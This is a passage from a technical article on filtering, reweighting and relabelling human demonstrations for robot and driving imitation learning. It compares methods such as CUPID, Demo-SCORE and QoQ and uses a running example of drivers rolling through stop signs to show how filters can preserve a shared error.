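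$$W=\sum_{d=1}^{3}\sum_{k}|X_d(k)|^2$$

$X_d(k)$ is the strength of frequency $k$ in the hand's position along axis $d$. They discard the demonstrations with the highest $W$. On two simulated tasks, each with 300 demonstrations from 15 novices, they removed half the data. The success rates of policies that received exact positions rose from 31 to 86 per cent on one task and from 44 to 79 per cent on the other. Policies that used camera images improved less, with success rates rising from 5 to 21 per cent and from 21 to 34 per cent. The ranking took ten seconds, while two competing methods took five or six hours.

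The researchers also visited a retirement facility, where five older adults each recorded 15 to 20 demonstrations of a robot opening a microwave. They used each person's recordings to fine-tune π0.5, a general robot policy from Physical Intelligence. With all the demonstrations, the policies succeeded in 15 per cent of attempts on average. Removing the 40 per cent of demonstrations with the highest $W$ raised the average to 38 per cent, and the policy improved for all five participants.

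The gains are large, but smoothness may not be the reason for them. Parseval's theorem, a standard identity, gives another expression for the score:

$$W=T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_t\rVert^2$$

$T$ is the number of recorded instants and $x_t$ is the hand's position at instant $t$. As defined, $W$ depends only on how long the demonstration lasts and how far the hand is from the coordinate origin. Following the same smooth path at half the speed makes $W$ about four times as high. Novices are slow as well as shaky, so the ranking may work mainly by removing long demonstrations. Sojib and colleagues found that $W$ ranked demonstrations better than path length or average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), but neither of those measures duration.

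This score would be harmful for a team trying to remove rolling stops, because adding a two-second halt to an otherwise identical ten-second pass raises $W$ by at least 20 per cent. If the 100 passes differed in no other way, discarding the highest-scoring half would remove all 30 full stops.

Other smoothness measures avoid the problem with duration. *Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) uses one from rehabilitation medicine that analyses the frequencies in the hand's speed. In the simulated Transport task, a policy trained on the 50 smoothest of 300 demonstrations had a 16 per cent higher success rate than one trained on all of them. The paper's second measure, the distance between a recorded path and a smoothed version of it, gave a 20 per cent improvement on a real block-pushing task with half the data.

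Kulkarni and colleagues explain these gains by assuming that skilled and clumsy operators intend the same action on average, but that clumsy operators' actions vary more around it. Discarding jerky demonstrations then reduces the variation without changing the average. This assumption doesn't hold for drivers who roll and drivers who stop, because they intend different actions. A practised roll can also be very smooth, so the filter may not discard it.

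### Seven filters and one early release

*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing a systematic local error. A program demonstrated picking up an object and carrying it to a goal in a simple simulator. In 40 per cent of the demonstrations, Bedi made the gripper open on the way, so the object fell. Seven filters then scored the demonstrations without labels showing which were faulty. For each filter, Bedi trained policies on 150 of the demonstrations it kept and tested them in 50 attempts, repeating the experiment three times.

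The table gives the results for four of the filters. The middle column is the chance that a filter scores a randomly chosen correct demonstration above a randomly chosen faulty one, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Filter | Correct one ranked higher | Policy's success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36% |
| Smoothness | 24% | 27% |
| Unusual action statistics | 54% | 35% |
| Agreement with the average path | 76% | 37% |
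| Similarity to the nearest demonstrations | 86% | 48% |
| Perfect filter using the hidden labels | 100% | 63% |

The smoothness filter ranked the faulty demonstration higher about three times in four. Policies trained with this filter also scored lower than those trained without one, although the difference is within the variation between repeats. The two filters based on where the arm and object went detected the error fairly well, but only one of them clearly improved the policy, and it recovered less than half of the possible gain.

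When demonstrations were shaky, trembling or shortened, filtering out those with unusual action statistics raised average success from 55 to 71 per cent, close to the 72 per cent achieved with a perfect filter. These averages varied widely between repeats, but they suggest that a filter's success at catching clumsy movement is a poor guide to whether it will catch a mistake that looks deliberate.

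Bedi's results are preliminary, since they come from one simulated task with errors that Bedi chose partly because action statistics would not reveal them. The experiment was also easier than the four-way stop in one respect, because 60 per cent of the demonstrations were correct. If 70 per cent had released the object early, the two better filters would probably have favoured early release, since those demonstrations would have supplied the average path and most of the nearest neighbours. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that intuitive quality measures can produce worse policies than choosing demonstrations at random. It favours judging demonstrations by the trained policy's performance, which requires test runs.

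### Layman V1.0 and its detector

Artificial errors may differ from the ones people make. To study human errors, Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, recruited 15 people with no experience of robotics. Their dataset, Layman V1.0, has 1,200 demonstrations of three simulated tasks and two real ones (closing a drawer and moving a spoon into a cup). The participants steered the robot by tilting a phone. Some struggled but finished the task, and others failed. The dataset also includes deliberate errors, such as picking up the spoon efficiently and then throwing it on the table.

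Their detector, BED, trains a policy and a weight for every demonstration at the same time:

$$\min_{\theta,w}\;\sum_{i} w_i\,\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\left(\pi_\theta(s)-a\right)^2,\qquad \sum_i w_i=m\,|D|,\quad 0\le w_i\le 1$$

$D_i$ is demonstration $i$, $|D_i|$ is its number of steps, $|D|$ is the number of demonstrations, and $m$ is the share of demonstrations the team believes are correct. A demonstration that the policy predicts badly adds a large error, so training lowers its weight $w_i$ towards zero. In most of the experiments, a further term penalised demonstrations that took an unusual path through the task. The team then discards demonstrations with weights near zero and trains its final policy on the rest.

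Sojib and Begum replaced a fifth of an expert's demonstrations with failed attempts. This cut the policy's success rate from 100 per cent to 20 per cent with the spoon and to zero with the drawer. After filtering with BED, both rates returned to 100 per cent. On the three simulated tasks, the success rate rose from 71 to 90 per cent, from 59 to 67 and from 23 to 52.

In the simulated task of moving a can, BED missed 13 of 30 deliberate errors but only 4 of 30 failed attempts. Sojib and Begum attribute this to efficient handling, which made the deliberate errors resemble correct demonstrations despite their different goal. Similarly, a driver who rolls through a junction resembles a careful driver for most of the approach.

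The detector explicitly assumes that correct demonstrations outnumber incorrect ones and are more alike. The first assumption holds in the pools used to test it, where 10 to 40 per cent of attempts failed, but not at the four-way stop. With $m=0.8$, BED has to drop 20 of the 100 passes. If it drops 20 full stops, the best single speed for the policy is 3.5 mph and the squared errors add up to 140. If it drops 20 rolls, the errors add up to 300. The objective therefore favours dropping the full stops, as the consensus filter did.

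The second assumption could in principle lead the method to keep the full stops. Real rolls vary in speed, while every full stop reaches zero, so the 30 most consistent passes are the correct ones. With $m=0.3$, keeping exactly those passes gives the lowest possible error. But to choose that value, the team would already have to know that only 30 per cent of drivers behave correctly. Training might also fail to reach this solution, because a policy that begins by fitting all the data predicts about 2.8 mph, which is closer to the rolls than to the full stops.

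### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

A fleet operator usually knows which person made each recording. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use this information in a method called ILEED, which learns a policy and each person's skill together. It describes demonstrator $i$'s behaviour in state $s$ as a mixture of the best policy $\pi^*$ and random choice:

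$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|},\qquad \rho_i(s)=\sigma\big(f(s)\cdot\omega_i\big)$$

$|A|$ is the number of possible actions. The list of numbers $f(s)$ describes which abilities the state requires, $\omega_i$ describes how good the person is at each, and $\sigma$ converts the match between them into a skill $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy and skills to make the recordings as probable as possible.

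Comparing demonstrations can combine the strengths of different people. In one experiment, three simulated demonstrators performed three tasks in a row. Each was an expert at one task and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. On a scale where 1 is close to perfect, the ILEED policy scored 0.70, the best demonstrator 0.44 and plain behavioral cloning 0.10. The expert was outnumbered two to one in every task, but the other two demonstrators did not consistently favor any alternative action.

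The gains on human data were smaller. On Robomimic's nut task, ILEED raised average success across seven combinations of operators from 61.6 to 66.4 per cent, but it brought no gain when all six operators were included. In this test ILEED gave each operator a single skill value for all states, because Beliaev and colleagues had found that letting skill vary between states did not help.

ILEED models low skill as randomness, so it cannot represent a demonstrator who is reliably wrong. Suppose rolling and stopping are the only actions, and every driver rolls through the empty stop in seven of ten passes. The recordings fit two explanations equally well: the drivers are fully skilled and the best policy is to roll 70 per cent of the time, or the best policy is always to roll and everyone's skill is 0.4, since $0.4\times1+0.6\times0.5=0.7$. But no skill value makes stopping the better action,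 because random choice alone cannot raise the rate of rolling above 50 per cent.

Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can sometimes resolve this ambiguity. If the empty stop requires the same abilities as other situations, a driver's skill there must be consistent with their skill elsewhere, which may rule out either 0.4 or 1. The proof assumes that the abilities each state requires are known in advance and that people's errors are random. Even then, ILEED can determine only how strongly the best policy favors rolling.

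When all demonstrators are weak in the same state but their errors are spread across different actions, ILEED can still identify the right action, for the same reason voting can. If all demonstrators have zero skill, every action is equally common and the recordings contain no information about which is best.

Differences between drivers do not solve the problem by themselves. Suppose 70 drivers always roll through the empty stop and 30 always stop. If rolling is correct, the model assigns probability 1 to what each of the 70 did and 1/2 to what each of the 30 did. If stopping is correct, those probabilities are swapped. The recordings are $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, times as probable if rolling is correct, so ILEED would classify the careful drivers as unskilled.

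If each driver has a single skill value, behaviour in other conditions could reverse that conclusion. A driver's action then counts roughly in proportion to $\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$, where $e$ is that driver's error rate elsewhere. If the 70 rollers err in 10 per cent of their other passes, the 30 careful drivers outweigh them only if they err less than about once in 170 passes. If the rollers err in only 2 per cent, that threshold falls to about once in 8,800. Drivers who share a local error are by definition seldom wrong elsewhere, so ILEED is much better suited to identifying generally poor drivers than to detecting an error that good drivers share.

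### Moving actions instead of discarding them

A filter can only keep or drop what people did. In 2025, Sagheb and Losey, in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, proposed a method that can also learn actions nobody demonstrated. Their algorithm, Counter-BC, assumes that all demonstrators are trying to show the same correct behaviour and that each recorded action lies close to the intended one. Around every recorded action $a$ it places a set of alternatives within a radius $\Delta$:

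$$C(s,a)=\{a':\lVert a'-a\rVert\le\Delta\},\qquad L(\theta)=\sum_{(s,a)}\;\sum_{a'\in C(s,a)}-\tilde\pi_\theta(a'\mid s)\,\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s)$$

$\tilde\pi_\theta$ denotes the policy's own probabilities, rescaled to add up to one within the set. The loss $L$ is lowest when the policy puts nearly all its probability on one action in the set, whether or not that action is the recorded one. Neural networks tend to choose similar actions in similar states, so training settles on a simple rule that stays close to most of the recorded actions. At $\Delta=0$ the method is ordinary behavioral cloning. If $\Delta$ is too large, the rule becomes too simple for the task.

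Sagheb and Losey had 20 people steer a simulated car across an intersection, balance a pole and play air hockey through a robot arm. Counter-BC improved the average score over behavioral cloning by 10 per cent at the intersection and 39 per cent with the pole. For air hockey, they trained each method 50 times on between 10 and 160 seconds of play, and the Counter-BC robot hit the puck more often than robots trained with three other methods. One of these was a simplified version of ILEED that had no information about who made each recording, so the result is not a fair test of ILEED.

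The method suits a player who means to hit the puck but aims slightly off. Sagheb and Losey simulated errors by adding noise centred on zero, so the noisy actions pointed at the right action on average. Rolling stops are not centred on the right action, and the outcome at the junction depends on the radius. With a radius of 2 mph, the only speed close enough to both the rolls and the full stops is 2 mph, which is still a roll. A full stop is close enough to every recording only when the radius reaches 4 mph, and then any speed from 0 to 4 mph satisfies the loss equally well. Sagheb and Losey advise separating demonstrators who have different goals before using the method.

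### Where comparison works

These results make the filters a sensible first pass over data from inexperienced robot operators. They can remove shaky movements and many failed attempts. If the company knows who made each recording, a few generally poor demonstrators should also stand out. The filters can also catch errors that a minority of demonstrators make, as long as they are applied to the part of the recording where the errors occur.

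Consensus filtering needs errors to be the minority in each condition, and a fleet's overall error rate can hide a condition where they are the majority. Of 100,000 passes in the earlier example, 500 are at empty four-way stops, where drivers roll through 350 times and stop 150 times. At the other junctions they slip 1,990 times. An ideal consensus filter would discard every pass that differs from what most drivers do in the same condition, removing both the 1,990 slips and the 150 full stops. The overall error rate would fall from 2.3 to 0.4 per cent, but the data would no longer contain any full stops at empty four-way stops.

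A team can avoid this by using the comparison to find disagreements and having a person resolve them. Software could sort the passes in each condition by their lowest speed and report any condition where the passes form two distinct groups. A reviewer would watch a few clips from each group, apply the written standard and choose which group to keep. At the empty four-way stop, the reviewer would keep the smaller group.

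## Filtering and reweighting by outcomes and rules

A reviewer who keeps the smaller group at the empty four-way stop relies on the written standard, which is not in the recordings. Researchers have built software that also uses evidence from outside the demonstrations: whether the task succeeded, a small set of trusted recordings, or a rule that a computer can check. Unlike a consensus filter, such software can keep what a minority did and discard what the majority did. If the evidence is poorly chosen, it can also do the reverse.

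### Learning from the policy's failures

Some demonstrations work for the person who performs them but fail when a robot copies them. For example, a person can pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, but the spoon may slip from a robot's grip. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) proposed Demo-SCORE, a filter that uses the policy's attempts at such demonstrations to identify them.

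The team trains a policy on all the data, runs it at several stages of training and notes which runs succeed. A small neural network, the classifier, learns to predict from the robot's state at one instant whether the run will succeed. Because a classifier may memorise the quirks of one set of runs, Chen and colleagues train one for each earlier stage and keep the one that best predicts outcomes at the last stage. It then scores each demonstration $D_i$ by its average predicted chance of success:

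$$\bar q(D_i)=\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{s\in D_i}q(\text{success}\mid s)$$

The team discards demonstrations that score below the classifier's average for its own training runs.

Chen and colleagues tested this on six mixtures of human and scripted demonstrations of a simulated robot placing a square nut on a peg. Filtering raised the policy's average success rate from 79.9 to 94.4 per cent. In one mixture, demonstrations of a scripted grasp outnumbered the human ones two to one, and the policy trained on the filtered data still reached 96.5 per cent. On four real tasks, the gain averaged almost 30 percentage points. Fewer than 100 runs can be enough to train and check the classifiers.

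Demo-SCORE assumes that every demonstration succeeded, that the policy's runs resemble the demonstrations, and that some runs succeed while others fail. The last assumption doesn't hold for rolling stops unless the team counts a roll as a failure. Otherwise, nearly every run through an empty junction counts as a success, and the classifier has almost no failures to learn from. A classifier also learns to detect whatever accompanies failure, even if it isn't the cause.

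### Influence functions

The direct way to find the cause would be to remove one demonstration, retrain the policy and test it again. Repeating this for thousands of demonstrations would cost far too much. An influence function estimates the answer without retraining:

$$f(\theta_{-i})-f(\theta)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}K^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the trained weights, $\theta_{-i}$ the weights after retraining without demonstration $i$, $n$ the number of demonstrations, and $f$ the result the team cares about. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient $\nabla\ell_i$ points in the direction that makes the policy fit demonstration $i$ worse, and the weights move that way when the demonstration is removed. The matrix $K$ holds the second derivatives of the average training loss and measures how strongly the data constrain the weights,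 so multiplying by its inverse gives the size of the move. Multiplying by $\nabla f$ then converts the move into a change in the result.

Suppose a policy has a single weight $\theta$, the speed at which it crosses the line, and trains on squared error. With 70 rolls at 4 mph and 30 full stops, $\theta$ is 2.8 mph. The loss on one roll is $(\theta-4)^2$, so its gradient is −2.4, and $K$ is 2. Removing that roll should change the speed by $-2.4/(2\times100)$, or −0.012 mph, and retraining without it gives a change of −0.0121 mph. Removing one full stop should raise the speed by 0.028 mph.

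Whether a demonstration looks harmful depends on $f$. Removing a rolling stop helps if the team wants a low speed at the line, even though most of the demonstrations are rolling stops, but removing a full stop helps if the team wants cars to clear the junction quickly. The calculation is equally valid for both goals.

The estimate is rougher for a real network. The formula describes small changes near a well-defined minimum, which large networks may not have. $K$ would also be too large to store, so engineers compress the gradients or leave $K$ out.

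### CUPID and its test runs

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, chose the policy's performance on the robot as the result $f$. They could not calculate its gradient directly, because nobody has an exact formula for how a change in the weights alters what happens to a real rope or box. A standard identity from reinforcement learning avoids the problem. It needs only the outcome of each test run and the effect of the weights on the probabilities of the actions taken:

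$$\text{score}(D_i)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\frac{R_r}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau_r}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)$$

The team runs the policy $m$ times for $T$ steps each. $R_r$ is 1 if run $\tau_r$ succeeded and −1 if it failed. The influence $I$ estimates how much extra weight on the recorded action $a$ in state $s$ would raise the log-probability of the action $a'$ that the policy took in state $s'$. A demonstration scores high if it made successful runs more likely and low if it made failed runs more likely. The team discards the lowest-scoring demonstrations or uses the scores to choose which new ones to add.

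Agia and colleagues used 100 runs for each simulated task and 25 for each real one. The benefit of filtering varied widely across three simulated Robomimic tasks with operators of mixed skill. About 15 per cent of the data was enough for the easy Lift task, while removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse on Square. Filtering helped considerably on Transport, which needs two arms. Demonstrations that people had labelled as better did not always produce better policies.

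One of the real tasks was tying a rope in a figure of eight, with 160 demonstrations at four levels of quality. CUPID improved the success rate by an average of 38 per cent across filtering old demonstrations and selecting new ones.

Another task, TuckBox, is closer to a systematic error because most demonstrations used the wrong method. In 80 of 120 demonstrations, the operator slid a box under a shelf. In the other 40, the operator first lifted it and set it down in front of the shelf. For the test, the researchers changed how weight was distributed inside the box, which the camera could not show, so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy always slid the box and failed every time. Demo-SCORE could not be used because there were no successful runs. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on its selections succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of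 attempts.

### The bookshelf task

In a third task, the robot had to pull a particular book off a shelf. If the book stood alone, a horizontal pull worked. If another book lay on top, the robot had to use a vertical pull, or the upper book would fall. The 120 demonstrations showed each motion equally often overall, but not equally often against each background.

| | White background | Dark background |
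|---|---|---|
| Book alone, horizontal pull | 60 | 0 |
| Book on top, vertical pull | 20 | 40 |

Three-quarters of the demonstrations against a white background showed a horizontal pull, so a policy could learn to choose the motion by the background's colour. This link between colour and motion is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the data but has nothing to do with the task. Agia and colleagues tested the policy against a white background, with small changes to the other books on the shelves. It succeeded in 44 per cent of 25 attempts, and often failed because it pulled horizontally when another book was on top.

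CUPID identified the horizontal pulls against white as the demonstrations that had made the failed runs likely. Filtering them out left a more balanced dataset, and the retrained policy succeeded in 84 per cent of attempts. With 25 attempts per policy, that is 21 successes compared with 11, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

Demo-SCORE appeared to associate failure with the stacked book, because the failed runs had it in common. A filter that does this discards vertical pulls, which the policy needed more of. Two filters based on measures of demonstration quality rated the horizontal pull higher because it varied less, and they brought almost no improvement.

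None of the 120 demonstrations contained a mistake. The horizontal pulls that CUPID removed were correct for a book standing alone, and they harmed the policy only because too many of them were recorded against a white background. A low score therefore identifies a demonstration that hurts the policy, whether or not the demonstrator made a mistake, so someone still has to watch the demonstration before calling it an error.

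### When a violation counts as success

CUPID had a useful signal in the TuckBox and bookshelf tasks because the wrong behaviour made the robot fail. Rolling through an empty junction almost never has a bad outcome, so CUPID would have little signal for filtering it out.

If a team counts every pass without a collision as a success and the policy always takes the most likely action, all 25 test runs are successful rolls. Since $R_r=1$ for every run, a demonstration's score depends only on how much it raises the policy's probability of rolling. Removing one roll from the 100 passes lowers that probability from 70 to 69.7 per cent, while removing one full stop raises it to 70.7 per cent. CUPID would therefore rank the full stops lowest and discard them first, as the consensus filter did. A measure that also rewarded speed, such as junctions cleared per minute, would favour rolling even if the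 policy sometimes stopped.

The remedy is to put the written standard into $R_r$, so that a run succeeds only if the car comes to a full stop before the line. Every run then counts as a failure, and the demonstrations of rolling stops rank lowest, as the sliding demonstrations did in TuckBox. But TuckBox had one good demonstration for every two bad ones, and Agia and colleagues tested no dataset as unbalanced as Tesla's estimate for stop signs, which was five full stops in 1,000 passes.

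### A small set of trusted recordings

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, use a small set $V$ of trusted demonstrations as the reference. Their method, QoQ, measures whether training on a recorded action would push the policy's weights in the same direction as training on a trusted one:

$$\text{score}(s,a)=\max_{(s',a')\in V}\;g(s',a')^{\top}g(s,a)$$

The vector $g$ is the gradient of the action's log-probability, scaled to length 1, so scores lie between −1 and 1. Taking the maximum compares each action with the most relevant trusted one, so that a reaching movement is not penalized for differing from a grasp. QoQ then averages the scores within each demonstration and keeps the highest-scoring demonstrations.

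In the single-weight example, rolls and full stops push the weight in opposite directions. If $V$ contains only full stops, every full stop in the pool scores 1 and every roll scores −1, however rare the full stops are. But if a single roll gets into $V$, every roll in the pool also scores 1, because QoQ takes the maximum. QoQ therefore depends on someone checking each trusted recording against the standard. A company that filled $V$ with its best customers' driving would probably include rolls, because good drivers make them too.

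Lee and colleagues first tested QoQ on a simulated robot putting a drinks can in the right bin. The pool held 100 successful and 100 failed demonstrations, and $V$ held ten successful ones. They removed the reach towards the can from $V$ because successful and failed demonstrations both included it. Successful demonstrations made up 99.4 per cent of the data QoQ kept, and the resulting policy succeeded in 99.2 per cent of attempts, against 76.0 per cent for the best competing method. In a test with a real robot grasping a banana, 40 of the 100 demonstrations missed the proper grasping point. The resulting policy succeeded in 86.7 per cent of attempts, against 56.7 per cent.

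The hardest test used DROID, a collection of robot recordings from many different places. Lee and colleagues took 200 attempts to pick up and place a pen or pencil, 133 successful and 67 failed. Rooms, camera positions and object locations all varied, which made successes and failures hard to tell apart. Using 20 trusted successes as a reference, QoQ chose 133 demonstrations, with a larger share of successes than either of two methods based on visual or movement similarity. Random selection would have given about two-thirds successes. Lee and colleagues measured only the filter's accuracy on DROID and did not train a policy on the selected demonstrations.

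In all three tests, QoQ was given the number of successful demonstrations, and failures never made up more than half of the pool. The results are good evidence that QoQ can separate successes from failures, but they don't show how well it works when nearly all demonstrators make the same error. QoQ also assumes that the trusted recordings come from the same type of robot as the pool.

If no trusted recordings exist, the policy's own runs can replace them. On a cabinet-opening task, Lee and colleagues scored each demonstration by its similarity to five successful policy runs minus its similarity to 15 failed ones. The policy improved, but this version, like CUPID, depends on how success is defined.

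### Checking driving logs against a rule

A team can often check driving recordings directly against traffic rules. The software has to detect when a rule applies and then test whether the driver followed it. For a stop sign, it finds the sign and the stop line on a map or in the camera images, confirms that the sign applies to the car's road, and compares the car's speed just before the line with the written standard.

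The team can drop the passes that fail, give more weight to those that succeed, or relabel the failures with the action the driver should have taken. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes relabelling for stop signs. If the recorded driver made a complete stop for a real sign, the training example keeps that driver's path. Otherwise, a hand-written program supplies a path that stops with the front bumper half a metre before the line. If a scene has no usable sign, the researchers insert one.

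They also include scenes in which the sign faces the cross street, from which the policy learns to drive on without braking. Without these scenes, it might learn to stop whenever it saw a stop sign. Each sign must be visible to a forward camera at several points on the approach, so that the policy does not have to act on information it lacks.

*TrafficSignBench* (2026), which has automatic checkers for 34 traffic signs, offers evidence that rule-following examples change behaviour. After retraining on examples from rule-following experts, a driving policy obeyed the sign and reached the destination in 72.3 per cent of simulated drives, up from 5.9 per cent. It still broke the rule in 3.4 per cent of drives. In another 24.7 per cent, it obeyed the sign but missed the destination, and the rule gives no information about how to get there.

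### How often drivers break the rules

Several studies have run such checks on public driving datasets. *SinD 2.0* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses drone footage of six junctions with traffic lights in four Chinese cities. Its software matches each vehicle to a lane and its signal, then records a violation if, for example, the vehicle crosses the stop line on red. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) compares speeds in Waymo's Open Motion dataset with the limit on the nearest lane, and checks whether each driver stayed three seconds behind the vehicle ahead. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024) applies fixed thresholds to the Lyft, nuPlan, Argoverse 2 and DeepUrban datasets.

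| Dataset | Violation | Rate | Likely labelling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SinD 2.0 | Motor vehicle runs a red light | 18% and 14% at the two worst junctions | Vehicle matched to the wrong signal |
| SinD 2.0 | Motor vehicle crosses a solid line before the stop line | 53% at the worst junction, 21–26% at three others | Errors in the map or the vehicle's position |
| Waymo Open Motion | Above the speed limit | Just under 40% | Vehicle matched to the wrong lane |
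| Waymo Open Motion | Less than three seconds behind | Just under 50% | Two overlapping detections |
| Four datasets | Faster than 14 m/s (50 km/h) | 0.8–6.3% | Same threshold on every road |
| Four datasets | Tyre over a solid line | 0.04–1.8% | Wrong vehicle size or heading |

Some of these errors are large, such as the recorded speeds of almost 100 metres per second that Kurenkov and colleagues found in the Lyft data and attribute to noise. Their fixed threshold also counts legal driving on fast roads as speeding and misses a car doing 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. Bogdoll and colleagues left out vehicles below 80 per cent of the limit to exclude parked cars and traffic jams, so their rate covers only drivers who were free to speed. Li and colleagues have not yet checked their labels by hand. Right turns on red are generally legal in China, so their red-light figures would be too high if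 the software counted these turns as violations.

The solid-line results depend heavily on the choice of denominator. Li and colleagues counted only vehicles approaching a junction, while Kurenkov and colleagues counted all tracked road users, many of whom were probably nowhere near a solid line. This difference must explain part of the gap between 53 per cent and less than 2 per cent. If the higher figure is right, most drivers at that one junction in Chongqing break the rule, and a policy that takes the most likely action would learn to break it every time.

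A precise rule can be hard to write. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) translated German rules for dual carriageways into logic and found gaps in the legal definitions. Its researchers refined their terms by testing them on real recordings, but left the false alarms and missed violations for later study. None of these studies counted full stops at stop signs, so they can't confirm or refute Tesla's 0.5 per cent figure.

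### The cost of finding rare correct examples

If that figure is right, a team that wants 10,000 clean full stops must search

$$\frac{10{,}000}{0.005}=2{,}000{,}000$$

passes. A fleet of a million cars that each meet one such junction a day would record that many in two days, while a test fleet of 100 cars would need about 55 years. The cars can run the check themselves and upload only the passes that meet the standard, which saves most of the storage.

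Accuracy is a harder problem. Suppose the software recognises 99 per cent of full stops but mistakes 1 per cent of rolls for full stops, perhaps because the speed sensor reads zero at very low speeds. From two million passes, it would collect 9,900 real full stops and 19,900 rolls, so two-thirds of the set would be wrong. For the set to be 95 per cent clean, the software could mistake only about one roll in 3,800. Reviewers could instead check all 29,800 clips, which would take about 250 hours at half a minute each.

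Dropping violations requires similar accuracy. Of 1,000 passes, 995 are rolls and five are full stops. Software that removed 99 per cent of the rolls would leave about ten, so rolling would still be the most likely action. Full stops become the majority only if the software removes more than 99.5 per cent of the rolls.

If the team reweights the data and drops nothing, each full stop has to count for more than $0.995/0.005=199$ rolls to tip the balance. Such heavy weights make training depend on very few drivers. Statisticians measure this with another form of effective sample size:

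$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With five full stops at weight 199 and 995 rolls at weight 1, the 1,000 passes are equivalent to about 20 equally weighted ones. If one of the five drivers always stops with the front wheels over the line, that habit gets a tenth of the total weight. More data solves this for a large fleet, because two million passes with the same proportions and weights are equivalent to about 40,000 equally weighted ones.

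Recording correct examples on purpose may be cheaper. Trained drivers told to stop fully could produce 10,000 clean passes in about 500 hours if they reached 20 suitable junctions an hour. But they would cover fewer places and kinds of weather than customers do.

### What a filter removes along with the error

Discarding a whole recording because of one bad second also removes the rest of its data. If hardly any drivers stop fully at night, a strict stop-sign filter may leave the policy with almost no nighttime examples of junctions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Demo-SCORE can narrow the range of situations a policy covers, and recommend using it in the final stage of training, after the policy has learned from a broader pool of data.

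Removing only the faulty part of a demonstration preserves more data. Demo-SCORE did almost as well when it filtered short segments as when it filtered whole demonstrations, with average success rates of 93.4 and 94.4 per cent respectively. Lee and colleagues had worse results when they selected individual actions, because QoQ picked too many grasping moments and too few reaching movements. A stop-sign rule avoids this problem because it identifies which few seconds to remove, so the rest of the drive can stay.

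Scoring demonstrations one at a time also tends to fill the dataset with near-duplicates. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends CUPID to deal with this. It separates each demonstration's overall contribution to success from the differences in how it affects individual test runs, then favours demonstrations that contribute to success and affect different runs from those already chosen. When both methods discarded half the data on the Square task, the policy trained on TUCO's selection succeeded 14.2 percentage points more often than the one trained on CUPID's. On three real tasks, each method chose 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations to add to ten real ones. The average success rate was 85.8 per cent with TUCO, 73.3 with CUPID, and 25.8 with either a random 600 or all 1,200.

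The few passes that satisfy a rule may also be unusual in other ways. For example, most of the drivers who stopped fully may have noticed a pedestrian on the pavement. A policy trained on those passes could learn to stop when there are people on the pavement and keep rolling when there are none, much as the bookshelf policy learned to rely on the background. Reviewers can check for this by comparing the scenes where drivers stopped with those where they rolled. Relabelling helps because it puts correct stops into the scenes where drivers rolled.

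Selecting recordings that follow a rule also selects whatever else those drivers do. A driver reading a phone may stop completely at an empty junction, wait four seconds and pull away without looking. The stop-sign check would pass this recording, and a weight of 199 would make it one of the most influential in the pool. The check therefore also has to cover how the driver pulls away, or reviewers have to watch the most heavily weighted recordings.

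## Training with rewards, rules and human corrections

Filtering and reweighting work only if at least one demonstrator in the pool did the right thing. When nearly everyone rolls through the empty four-way stop, a small fleet's data may contain no full stops. Developers then need a signal from outside the demonstrations. They can reward the policy based on its actions, constrain it with fixed rules, or have people correct it while it runs.

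### Combining imitation with a reward

A developer can add a reward to the behavioral-cloning objective, as Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, did at Waymo:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

The first term is the total reward the policy can expect when it drives. $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and the discount $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The second term is behavioral cloning on the recorded dataset $D$. The larger the weight $\lambda$, the more reward it takes to move the policy away from recorded behaviour. Only the reward matters when $\lambda$ is zero, and the policy copies people when $\lambda$ is very large. In situations that are rare in $D$, the reward dominates whatever the weight,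 because there is little to copy.

The reward consisted of separate penalties for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. The training data covered more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco. Lu and colleagues tested the policies in a simulator where all other road users repeated their recorded movements, and counted a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road.

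In the hardest 1 per cent of scenes, the combined policy failed 2.6 per cent of the time, compared with 5.8 per cent for behavioral cloning, 4.3 per cent for reinforcement learning alone, and 4.2 per cent for an imitation method that also trained in the simulator. But across all scenes, the imitation method did slightly better than the combined policy, failing 2.5 per cent of the time against 2.8 per cent. The combined policy was also slow, covering 88 per cent of the human driver's distance, against 98 per cent for cloning.

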